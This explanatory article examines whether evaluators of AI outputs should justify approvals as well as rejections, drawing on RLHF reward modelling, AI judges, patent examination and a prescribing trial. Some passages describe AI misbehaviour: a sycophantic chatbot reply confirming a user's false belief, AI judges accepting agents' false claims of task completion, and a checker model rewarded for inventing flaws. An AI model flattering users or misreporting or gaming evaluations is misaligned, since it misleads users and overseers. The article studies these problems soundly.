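# Requiring evaluators to justify approvals as well as rejections of AI model outputs

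## How model outputs are judged, and who has to give reasons

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub's Copilot, learn part of their behaviour from judgements of their outputs. An evaluator reads an output and approves or rejects it. Evaluators may be paid annotators, ordinary users or, increasingly, other AI models. Developers collect these judgements in bulk and train later versions of the model on them.

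Evaluators are often asked to explain why they rejected an output but can approve one with a single click. If approvals also required a justification, evaluators would have to write or mark reasons supporting those verdicts too. This would take more of their time, so the requirement is worthwhile only if it improves the evaluations or the model trained on them.

### From one output to a trained model

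Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Einstein failed maths at school, so bad grades can't matter much. Einstein actually did well in maths. The model drafts two replies. Reply A corrects the story before discussing grades. Reply B agrees and tells the user that they are in excellent company.

An evaluator then chooses between the replies. Companies do this differently, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents one version in detail. The dataset, from the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 pairs of replies. Three to five annotators independently judge each pair on six grades, from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, and can also mark that neither reply is valid. The team keeps the three scores that agree best, averages them and rounds the result. If four annotators gave reply A a lead of 3, 2, 2 and −1, the team would drop the −1. The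 other three would average about 2.3, which rounds to 2, meaning "A is better than B". Developers call a collection of such records preference data.

Nobody can compare every reply the chatbot will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what evaluators would choose. In the standard design, as set out by Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, a language model gets a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number, the reward. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects rewards to choices:

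P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. The right-hand side applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, to the difference between them. Only the difference matters, so if A's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that an evaluator prefers A, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The reward model's penalty is 0.31 (the negative logarithm of 0.73) if the evaluators chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case training lowers A's reward and raises B's.

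Once the reward model predicts choices well enough, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can also use feedback from ordinary users in this process. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recount in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with other comparison data to train reward models for GPT-4, which made things up less often than GPT-3.5.

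The Bradley-Terry formula uses only which reply won, so it has no place for written reasons. Even the strength of the preference often goes unused. According to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce graded scores to a chosen and a rejected reply. Meta included preference strength in the reward model for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after the gains had shrunk. With this kind of reward model, a justification can affect the trained chatbot only through the label. The evaluator might notice something while writing and change their choice, or a supervisor might read the reasons and discard the label.

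### Single verdicts and comparisons

The Einstein example is a comparison, but much evaluation judges one output at a time, as when a user gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, or a programmer accepts or refuses AI-written code. Developers can train on these single verdicts too. Some reward models learn from answers individually labeled right or wrong, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same book, mentions training algorithms designed for thumbs-style signals. Rankings remain more common.

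The meaning of an approval depends considerably on the format. A thumbs up means that the output is good enough. In a comparison, one label approves one output and rejects the other, so the approval is only relative, and one reply wins even if both are bad. Lambert points out that the winning reply is often just clearer, safer or less wrong than its rival, rather than correct. The NVIDIA annotators could reject both replies, but Wang and colleagues removed every pair for which even one annotator had done so. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs therefore has no examples in which the evaluators rejected both replies.

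Comparisons also make the phrase "justify the approval" ambiguous. An evaluator who picks reply A could write that A corrects a popular myth, that B repeats one, or both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave annotators on an earlier NVIDIA dataset sample justifications that differ in this way. One praises the winner's formatting and its extra facts about photosynthesis, while another only lists the loser's mistakes. Both would satisfy a rule that every choice needs reasons, but the second explains only the rejection. Anyone who wants a comparison to include reasons for approval would have to ask for them separately for each reply.

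### Four possible rules

An organisation that collects verdicts can ask for reasons for rejections only, approvals only, both, or neither. Asking for reasons for only one kind of verdict is a one-sided requirement, and asking for them for both is a two-sided requirement.

Visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, see two replies and pick one or call a tie, without giving a reason. The Allen Institute for AI's demonstration site likewise collects only a thumbs up or thumbs down.

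It is common to require reasons only for rejections, and software development has a strict version of this rule. On GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the specification for programs that submit reviews, requires a reviewer who requests changes to include text, but lets one who approves leave it empty. The rule now covers a good deal of AI work, because Copilot also writes pull requests. GitHub asks people to review these as thoroughly as any others. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub also doesn't count one from the person who asked Copilot for the work, but the other reviewers can still approve without giving a reason.

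Product feedback forms also tend to ask for reasons only after a rejection, though less strictly. Programmers can rate Copilot's comments on their code, and GitHub describes an optional list of reasons and a comment field after a thumbs down, but no such step after a thumbs up. Cloudscape, the design system of Amazon's cloud business, gives similar general advice in *Generative AI feedback*, where a thumbs down leads to a follow-up question and a thumbs up just fills in the icon. ChatGPT's form has changed. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that in May 2023 a text box opened after either rating. A year later, a thumbs down opened a list of ready-made categories, and OpenAI still directs users who want to report a reply to click the thumbs down and use a menu labelled "Select an issue".

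Few AI products appear to require reasons only for approvals. A clear example would be a clinic where doctors must explain why they are sending an AI-drafted letter but can discard one without explanation. The nearest real case is only loosely similar. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let programmers give a reason when they "resolve" one of Copilot's review comments, that is, mark it as dealt with. But the reason is optional, and a programmer may resolve a comment either because it was right and the code is now fixed, or because it was wrong and not worth a reply.

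HelpSteer3-Preference is again the best-documented case of collecting reasons for both verdicts. Wang and colleagues required annotators to justify every choice in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words in total. Since these choices are comparisons, the ambiguity about winners and losers applies. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided it by having annotators write out their reasoning for single verdicts, both successes and failures. Sophos, a security company, offers users of its AI assistant optional reason tags after either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down (*Give feedback*).

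Written feedback is optional in several of these examples. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs and 29% had ever sent written feedback. About a quarter of those who wrote did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT, while just over half of the thumb users clicked that often. The researchers stress that the sample leans towards early enthusiasts and does not represent any wider population, but the gap is wide. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were also somewhat more likely to write. An optional box therefore collects reasons from a keen minority, and those reasons are poor evidence of what everyone else would write if they had to. Companies still have a motive for leaving the box optional. Cloudscape warns designers that too many follow-up questions can put users off giving feedback at all.

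### When the evaluator is an AI model

Much of this work no longer involves people. Human preference data are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data company at around $500,000, and many new teams use verdicts from AI models instead. Companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI for the latest commercial models. Sun and colleagues describe AI judges as fast becoming standard practice for agents that operate a computer by themselves, where a single run can last a hundred steps. Copilot can comment on pull requests and, if a project's owners enable it, approve them.

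AI judges usually give reasons for every verdict. A widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the judge to compare two replies, write a short explanation and then name the winner. Reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict are called generative reward models. They are one part of the field where the text of a justification can matter directly, because developers can train these models on written reasons as well as labels.

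Requiring AI judges to justify approvals as well as rejections adds little burden, because models don't tire of writing, but it doesn't guarantee that their approvals are correct. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges on recorded agent runs and asked each to briefly justify its verdict, whether it was an approval or a rejection. The judges still accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, typically because the agent had declared the task complete and the judge accepted that claim. The test had no comparison group of judges that gave verdicts without reasons, so the justifications may still have prevented some errors.

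### Sycophancy

Reply B in the Einstein example shows sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. It confirms the user's mistaken belief and adds a compliment.

Evaluators can teach a model to do this without meaning to. An evaluator who also believes the Einstein story will see nothing wrong with reply B, and one who knows it is false may still like the reply's tone. If enough evaluators approve replies like it, the reward model will give agreement a higher reward, and the chatbot will learn to agree. Lambert observes that such biases reflect human failings that the instructions to annotators often don't cover. NVIDIA's instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference covered this one at least partly, because Wang and colleagues told annotators to prefer the reply that challenges a false premise in the question. Someone other than the person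 who wrote the prompt could also judge the replies, since a stranger has less stake in being agreed with. That is hard to arrange in a live conversation, where the same person has to read one reply before writing the next message.

Requiring a justification is a different kind of safeguard. An evaluator who approved reply B would have to write down why, and "it agrees with the user" would look like a weak reason. Having to write it might prompt the evaluator to check the facts again. Or the evaluator might write "friendly and encouraging", which is true, and approve the reply anyway. Whether it is worth requiring reasons for approvals as well as rejections depends on how often the requirement improves the labels, and on how training uses those labels and the reasons attached to them.

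## Why a reason for approval differs from a reason for rejection

An evaluator who rejects a piece of code can write "it crashes when the list is empty", and anyone can check this by running the code on an empty list. An evaluator who approves the code can't justify the decision as briefly. "It works when the list is empty" may be true, but the code could still fail on negative numbers or delete a file it shouldn't touch.

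The difference comes from what the two verdicts claim:

1. An evaluator should reject an output that has at least one serious flaw and approve an output that has none.
2. Showing one serious flaw is therefore enough to justify a rejection.
3. Once someone has pointed out a flaw, a reader can usually check it without going through the rest of the output.
4. To justify an approval just as firmly, the evaluator would have to show that no part of the output has a serious flaw of any kind.
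5. A quotation shows what one passage is like and leaves open what the others are like.

A single quotation from the output can justify a rejection but not an approval. The evaluator may have excellent grounds for approving, but those grounds come from the search for flaws (where the evaluator looked, what for and how carefully), and a reader can't see the search by looking at the output.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, OpenAI researchers Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries, assuming that people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can find one. People who saw the models' suggestions reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

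### A task where rejections were harder to justify

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, found the same problem in reverse. They paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and required them to support each verdict by copying two or three sentences from the page. If the search is about adopting a dog, one passage listing dogs that need a home proves the page relevant, but no passage can prove a page irrelevant, because the useful part may be further down. Here the favourable verdict was the easy one to justify, so the difference depends on whether the evaluator claims that something is present or absent, not on whether the verdict is an approval or a rejection.

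Workers who had to prove that a page was irrelevant most often quoted a passage showing what it was actually about. For a search for the homepage of a Minnesota radio programme, one worker quoted an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. Other workers quoted an error message or placeholder Latin. Some chose a stock sentence saying that the text hadn't helped them, which the researchers had intended for pages where only the pictures mattered, and some wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues found this understandable, since a worker could hardly prove a page irrelevant without pasting in all of it.

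The researchers considered requiring reasons only for "relevant" verdicts, but required them for both. They feared that workers would choose "not relevant" more often if it took less effort. They also wouldn't have known the reasoning behind those verdicts. They didn't test the alternative.

The inconclusive reasons were still useful. One worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" but quoted a passage saying that the dogs listed there all needed a new home. No quotation could have proved the page irrelevant, but this one showed that the worker was wrong. A second worker, who saw both the verdict and the quotation, reversed the verdict.

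An approval without a reason doesn't show how carefully the evaluator checked the output. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes a dataset in which annotators highlighted personal attacks in online comments. If a comment contained no attack, they highlighted nothing, so a reader can't tell whether an annotator read it carefully or barely looked at it.

### A proof, a code change and an essay

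The argument fits mathematical proofs best, because one false step can ruin a proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this difference to label proofs automatically in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A model examines each proof several times. When it reports a flaw, further runs check whether the flaw is real, and the proof gets a low score only if enough of these reports are confirmed. If no attempt finds a real flaw, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to human experts. The reason for an approval in this system is therefore that repeated attempts to reject the proof failed. On the hardest competition problems, the search for a solution could stop once a proof had passed all 64 checks.

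Repeating the checks makes an approval more credible but does not prove the claim correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI models in economic theory, points out that a checker's failure to refute a claim shows only that the attempts it made failed, and that the checker may share a mistaken assumption with the model that wrote the argument.

Human experts miss errors too. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a method that rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. They then examined proofs that the method had rejected but human graders had marked correct. When GPT-5 did the checking, 9 of 20 such rejections identified a critical error that the graders had missed, 9 identified minor errors, and 2 were nonsense. With a much smaller model, 18 of the 20 were nonsense. Someone therefore still has to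 check each stated flaw, although this is easy to do. Shao and colleagues had a similar problem. Their first training method could fully reward a model that gave a bad proof the right score but invented the flaws, so they trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws existed.

Formal proofs are an exception. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The system in *Ax-Prover* (2025) accepts a proof only if the file compiles without errors and contains no "sorry", the word Lean users put in place of a missing step. Anyone can rerun that check, and it covers the entire proof, but it can't establish whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

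Software tests cover only the cases that someone thought to test. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents. It found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Maintainers who rejected a change also categorized the reason as failure to solve the problem, damage to other code, or poor code quality. The form had no such categories for acceptances, although maintainers could comment on any change.

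A flaw can survive years of scrutiny. VentureBeat reports that a bug sat for 27 years in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, while auditors read the code and automated tools attacked it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview eventually found the bug. The reason for rejecting that code is short and easy to test, since two packets of data can crash any server that runs it.

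Code also shows that the first step of the argument is too strict, because reviewers don't demand perfection. *What Google taught me about code reviews*, published by freeCodeCamp, quotes Google's rule that reviewers should approve a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code. Deciding which flaws are serious is also partly a matter of judgement. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. An approval therefore means something definite only if the evaluator says which flaws it rules out. Google divides the approval among several people. According to its account of its practices on the website of Abseil, one of its open-source projects, any engineer can say that a change looks good, but an owner of that part of the codebase must agree that it belongs there, and someone else vouches for the style. Each of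 them still claims that the change has no serious flaws of a certain kind, but has less to check.

The argument works least well for essays. A reader can check an invented quotation or a wrong date, and a teacher might fail an essay for either. But an essay can also deserve approval despite several small errors, or rejection because it is dull throughout. In those cases the evaluator has to weigh the whole essay, and no single sentence from it would justify either verdict. Saunders and colleagues add that people can often recognise poor quality, such as a smile that looks false, without being able to explain it.

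### Omissions and comparisons

Some rejections also claim that something is absent. If an evaluator writes "it never answers the question", a reader has to read the whole output to confirm this. Saunders and colleagues give a milder example, in which a model had to summarise the setting of a story about a king named Minecraft Steve. The summary described a medieval kingdom and was criticised for not mentioning that the setting was a video game, an omission that no quotation from the summary can prove.

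A complaint that a summary leaves something out is easier to check than an approval, because it names one missing thing and the reader knows what to look for. An approval implies that nothing important is missing, so the reader has no single thing to look for. Anyone who thinks the complaint is wrong can refute it by quoting the passage that supplies the missing material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a system with this rule. One model reports possible gaps in a rewritten version of a proof, and a second may dismiss a report only by quoting the part of the original proof that fills the gap. The difference matters more for longer outputs, since a reader can check all of a two-sentence reply in seconds.

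Comparisons are different because approving a reply means only that it is better than the other one. In the Einstein example, "B repeats a myth" is easy to check, but it makes A the better reply only if A contains nothing as bad. Praising A for correcting the myth doesn't rule out an equally bad error elsewhere in A either. In a pure comparison, reasons for the winner and reasons against the loser are therefore equally incomplete. The two kinds of reason differ again when the evaluator must also say whether each reply is acceptable.

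### Four ways to justify an approval

Evaluators can rarely prove that an output has no serious flaws, so if they are required to justify approvals, they will usually give something weaker than proof. These justifications vary in strength, and a good way to compare them is to ask what would show each one to be false. Suppose the evaluator approves reply A, which corrects the Einstein story.

When an evaluator justifies an approval with general praise, such as "clear and helpful", almost nothing could show the reason to be false. If someone found a serious mistake in the reply, the evaluator could say that the rest was still helpful. In *How to review code effectively* (2023), Vessels, a GitHub engineer who has reviewed more than 7,000 pull requests, warns that an approval with no comments can leave a programmer wondering whether the review was thorough, and "clear and helpful" would hardly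 reassure them. Vessels suggests that reviewers at least restate what they think the change is for, so that the programmer can see whether the reviewer has misunderstood it.

An evaluator can justify an approval by quoting a merit of the output, such as "it corrects the myth that Einstein failed maths". This justification is false if the reply contains no such correction or the correction is wrong. But it remains true if the reply has a serious flaw elsewhere, so an evaluator can give a true reason for a wrong verdict. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) presents an algorithm that looks for passages supporting whichever label it is given, including the wrong one. People can do this too, because most bad outputs contain something to praise. Quoting a merit does at least suggest that the evaluator read part of the output, which is one reason Vessels recommends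 it.

An evaluator can justify an approval by listing the checks they made, such as "I compared the claim about Einstein with a biography and looked for advice that could harm the student". The list is false if the evaluator didn't make these checks, or if someone who repeats them gets a different result. If the reply misstates some other fact, the list is still true, but a reader can see from it that the evaluator didn't check that fact.

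A list supports an approval only if the checks together cover everything that matters. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models understand this condition. Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain title. A complete list of the papers in the main track can't justify answering "no", because the paper may have been in another track. The right answer is "unknown". The researchers gave three fairly small models many questions with incomplete or overly narrow evidence and counted how often they wrongly answered "no":

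| Instructions to the model | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 37% | 41% | 76% |
| Explanation of the rule | 27% | 13% | 45% |
| Write out what the question and the evidence cover | 20% | 13% | 56% |

Models did better when they wrote out the coverage than when they had no special instructions, but only one model did better writing it out than with a plain explanation of the rule. When models wrote out the coverage and still got the answer wrong, their first mistake was most often in describing the evidence. A reader could have caught that mistake by checking the description against the evidence.

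Individual checks can also provide too little evidence. Some simulations in *Theorist Toolbox* used only one random starting point, so "I ran a simulation and it agreed" would be true but would only weakly support approval.

An evaluator can justify an approval by answering the strongest objection to the output. For example, the evaluator might write "correcting a student who is already upset might seem unkind, but the reply goes on to explain how to recover from a bad grade". This reason fails if the reply doesn't explain that or explains it badly. It also fails if someone can raise a stronger objection, because the evaluator has claimed that this is the strongest one. A single serious flaw anywhere in the output would therefore refute it, which isn't true of general praise or quoted merits.

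Finding the strongest objection is difficult. Saunders and colleagues tried to automate this by having a model write several criticisms of an answer and using a score to pick the most helpful one. They counted the answer as good if even that criticism scored low, and used this method to tell honest answers from deliberately misleading ones. Generating more criticisms improved the results, but the method never did as well as a model that directly predicted whether an answer had flaws. The researchers suspected that their score favoured nitpicking over serious criticism. Human evaluators could also, by mistake or on purpose, answer the complaint that a reply is a little long and ignore a false claim in it.

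## How the effort of giving reasons shifts verdicts

Writing a reason takes effort, even if the reason is as weak as "clear and helpful". If reviewers must explain rejections but can approve with one click, those who are tired and unsure about an output have a motive to approve it. Requiring reasons only for approvals creates a motive to reject, as Kutlu and colleagues feared it would in their relevance task.

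When a rule about giving reasons changes evaluators' verdicts, it may have moved their approval threshold (how sure they must be that an output is good before approving it) or improved their discrimination (how well they tell good outputs from bad ones). The two effects are easy to confuse because a higher threshold and better discrimination both reduce the number of bad outputs approved. But evaluators who have only raised their threshold also reject more good outputs.

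### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an evaluator has read an output and thinks it is good with probability q. Let L_A be the loss from wrongly approving a bad output and L_R the loss from wrongly rejecting a good one. Let k_A and k_R be the effort of justifying an approval and a rejection. All four are measured in the same units, as the evaluator feels them.

Approving costs k_A for certain, plus L_A if the output is bad, which has probability 1 − q. Rejecting costs k_R for certain, plus L_R if the output is good:

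expected cost of approving = k_A + (1 − q) × L_A

expected cost of rejecting = k_R + q × L_R

The evaluator does better by approving when the first line is smaller than the second. Rearranged, that means approving when

q > (L_A + k_A − k_R) / (L_A + L_R)

Verdicts depend only on the difference between the effort of justifying an approval and the effort of justifying a rejection. Suppose either kind of mistake counts as a loss of 1 and writing a reason counts as a loss of 0.2. If only rejections need reasons, the evaluator approves any output with more than a (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 chance of being good, including some that are more likely bad than good. If only approvals need reasons, the threshold is 0.6. If both need them, the efforts cancel and the threshold is 0.5, the same as if neither did.

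How far the threshold moves depends on how much the evaluator cares about being wrong. If the evaluator weighted both mistakes at 10 instead of 1, requiring reasons only for rejections would lower the threshold from 0.5 to just 0.49. If both were weighted at 0.1, the formula gives −0.5, and the evaluator would approve everything because no probability is below zero. A paid annotator whose mistakes nobody checks may be close to that position, and could approve an output despite serious doubts just to avoid a little typing. Requiring reasons for both verdicts would remove this motive to approve, but it wouldn't encourage the annotator to read the output carefully.

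### What a moved threshold does to the labels

Suppose that half of all outputs are good, and that the evaluator sums up everything they notice about an output in a single score. The scores of good and bad outputs follow separate normal distributions with the same spread, but the average good output scores one standard deviation higher than the average bad one. The distributions overlap so much that the evaluator will make many mistakes wherever the threshold is.

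A score halfway between the two averages leaves the evaluator at q = 0.5. If x is how far a score lies above that midpoint, in standard deviations, and d is the gap between the averages, then

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × x))

This is the same logistic function that turns rewards into choices in the Bradley-Terry formula. With d = 1, q is 0.4 at about 0.41 standard deviations below the midpoint and 0.6 at about 0.41 above it. The average bad output scores 0.5 below the midpoint, so a bad output has to score 0.09 above that average to pass the 0.4 threshold, which 46% do, and 0.91 above it to pass the 0.6 threshold, which 18% do.

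| Verdicts that need reasons | Threshold | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 0.4 | 46% | 18% | 68% |
| Both, or neither | 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 69% |
| Approvals only | 0.6 | 18% | 46% | 68% |
| Both, with d raised to 1.5 | 0.5 | 23% | 23% | 77% |

Requiring reasons for approvals instead of rejections cuts wrong approvals by more than half, but it doesn't make the evaluator more accurate overall, because wrong rejections rise by the same amount. Accuracy improves only in the last row, where the gap between good and bad outputs widens to 1.5 standard deviations. The gap might widen if having to write a reason made the evaluator reread the output and notice more.

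An organisation that has required reasons only for rejections and now requires them for approvals too can therefore misread the results. In the example, the share of bad outputs that get through drops from 46% to 31%. If the organisation audits only that share, it may conclude that its evaluators have become more careful, even though they haven't. It would also have to check a sample of rejected outputs to find out whether they had.

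A shifted threshold can still benefit the organisation. The evaluator in the example weighs both mistakes equally, but the organisation may not. If a wrong approval does it three times as much harm as a wrong rejection, as it might when the output is code for a bank, its average loss per output is 0.78 when only rejections need reasons, 0.62 when both do and 0.51 when only approvals do. Requiring reasons only for approvals is then best, before counting the evaluators' time, although nobody's judgement has improved. A reward model trained on the verdicts would also learn from the shifted labels.

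The argument applies mainly to verdicts on single outputs, because evaluators comparing outputs must give a reason whichever one they choose. The effort could still push them towards calling a tie, if ties need no reason, or towards whichever choice is easier to write about.

### Equal word counts, unequal effort

Requiring reasons for both verdicts brings the threshold back to 0.5 only if the two reasons take equal effort, and asking for the same number of words doesn't guarantee that. An evaluator can write ten words of general praise without rereading anything, but may need a long search to write ten words about a specific flaw. If justifying a rejection still takes an effort of 0.2 but praise takes only 0.05, the threshold is 0.425, which is close to the 0.4 that results when only rejections need reasons.

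Stricter standards for approvals could instead raise the threshold. If the evaluator has to list every check they made and answer the strongest objection, the effort of justifying an approval might be 0.4, and the threshold would rise to 0.6. An organisation can therefore move the threshold by changing what it accepts as a reason, even while it requires reasons for both approvals and rejections.

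The formula treats the effort of rejecting as fixed, but that effort depends on the output. An evaluator who has seen a program crash can justify rejecting it in seconds, but one who only suspects a fault has to find it first, and may approve the output if they can't.

### Patent examiners, who must explain refusals

American patent examiners have to give reasons only for rejections. The law presumes that an application is valid when it arrives, so an examiner who doesn't set out reasons for refusing it must grant the patent, as Frakes and Wasserman explain in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014).

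Assembling good reasons to refuse a patent can take a long time. To argue that an invention is not new, an examiner has to find a single earlier document that already describes it. Arguing that it is obvious usually takes longer, because the examiner has to start with a document that covers part of the invention, add others or general knowledge in the field to cover the rest, and decide whether a skilled person would have thought of combining them. But a notice granting the patent "essentially requires no justification", as Frakes and Wasserman put it in a revised version of the paper.

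Every examiner in the study had to justify grants under this rule, so the researchers compared examiners who had different amounts of time per application. The Patent Office allows an examiner fewer hours per application with each promotion to a higher grade. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at the junior grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, the same grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

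The revised analysis covers more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so that naturally lenient examiners who rose to the top wouldn't distort the result. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better inventions. As a check, the researchers looked at whether the applicant was a large organisation and whether it had already filed in Europe or Japan, which an examiner can't influence, and found that neither changed much with promotion.

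The grant rate rose with every promotion. Examiners at GS-14 have about half the time they had at GS-7, and their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher, or 10.3 points higher after the researchers controlled for years of experience. Overall, 68% of applications in the data were granted. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the Patent Office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

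Between promotions, the grant rate eventually drifted down. Examiners who stayed at GS-14 for nine years or more ended up over 5 points below their rate when they entered the grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write good rejections faster, until the next promotion gives them less time. This matches the formula if k_R falls with practice and jumps at each promotion.

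Less supervision could also explain the rise. The last two promotions let examiners sign off on some and then all of their own decisions, and examiners who are no longer being watched might be less thorough. Frakes and Wasserman doubt that this is the main cause. The grant rate also rose after earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most time, fell the most. And supervisors would have to relax abruptly at each promotion and then gradually become stricter again to produce the same pattern. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally ease off earlier than the rules require.

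If time pressure is the cause, the threshold has moved towards approval, because a rejection that takes ten hours uses a larger share of an examiner's time when they have 23 hours than when they have 45. But examiners probably also got worse at telling good applications from bad ones, because they seem to have searched less. The share of earlier documents cited in granted patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after allowing for experience. The researchers acknowledge that citations are a rough measure of searching, and these come only from applications that succeeded.

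Poorer evidence would normally lead to more wrong grants and more wrong refusals. Under this rule it leads mainly to wrong grants, because an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to approve. Frakes and Wasserman use this to explain why time pressure should bias decisions instead of just making them more erratic. An examiner could save time by writing a vague refusal, but would then have to deal with the applicant's response.

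To judge the quality of the extra patents, the researchers looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these patents, 44% had succeeded at both foreign offices. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded at both than those granted at GS-7. The extra patents were therefore weaker than average, but this doesn't separate the two effects. Even if examiners had remained equally able to tell good applications from bad, a lower threshold would have let in weaker applications, because the additional approvals would be the ones they had been least sure about. Separating the effects would require knowing how many good applications examiners refused at each grade, but the study has foreign decisions only for inventions that had won an American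 patent.

The closest parallel among AI evaluators is someone who reviews Copilot's pull requests. Requesting changes means writing a comment now and looking at the code again later, while approving finishes the review. A user who clicks thumbs down has no second review to do, so they should be less inclined to approve just to avoid work. Requiring reasons for approval would reduce the imbalance in effort in either case. However, it wouldn't give a hurried reviewer more time to look for faults, and writing the reasons would take up some of the time they have.

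### Clinicians, who had to explain prescriptions

A large medical trial tested the opposite rule. If prescribing a drug counts as approving it, only approvals needed a justification. Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, although viruses cause most of these illnesses and antibiotics don't work against viruses. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial's protocol, a plan published in advance. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these conditions, a computer alert summarised the official advice against it and prompted the clinician to write a reason. The clinician could cancel the order without giving one.

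The trial ran for 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, some or all of three measures: the request for a justification, a list of alternative treatments, and regular emails comparing clinicians with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Everyone, including the control group, received training on the guidelines.

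In practices that required justifications, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so most of the drop would probably have happened anyway. After adjusting for earlier trends and the other measures, the estimated additional reduction from justification was 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

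An earlier pilot study at one Chicago clinic, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), tested the same three measures on 28 clinicians and found no such effect. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians who had to justify it and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who didn't. The estimated odds of prescribing were almost identical in the two groups, with a ratio of 0.98, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the data were consistent with justification cutting the odds by more than half or more than doubling them.

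The clinicians in the pilot may have changed simply because they knew that researchers were watching. The rate among ten doctors at the same clinic who hadn't joined the study fell much less, from 35.3% to 28.6%. With rates already near 5%, there was also little room for justification to reduce them further. The systematic review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* compares the pilot with the full trial and notes that the trial used the same methods with greater statistical power. The pilot is weak evidence against the trial's result, but it shows why a control group is useful. Without one, anyone comparing the before and after figures for the clinicians who wrote justifications would have attributed a drop of 17.5 points to the requirement.

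### Why the prescriptions fell

The formula accounts for the direction of the trial's result, because a burden on prescribing raises the threshold for doing it. It may also explain why a higher threshold was an improvement here. According to the protocol, clinicians feel pressure from patients who want a prescription. Disappointing a patient is unpleasant whether or not the refusal is medically right, so it works like k_R and lowers the threshold. A burden on prescribing can cancel this out. If facing a disappointed patient and justifying a prescription each carry a burden of 0.2, the threshold goes from 0.4 back to 0.5.

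Typing was probably only a small part of the burden of giving a reason. The alert told clinicians that their reason would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If they left the box empty, the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear there instead, so avoiding the writing meant accepting a small public embarrassment. The alert also reminded them of the guideline and made not prescribing look like the normal choice. Persell and colleagues expected all of these influences to contribute, and the trial can't separate them. The emails comparing clinicians with their peers required no writing, yet they reduced inappropriate prescribing by an estimated 5.2 points, nearly as much as justification did.

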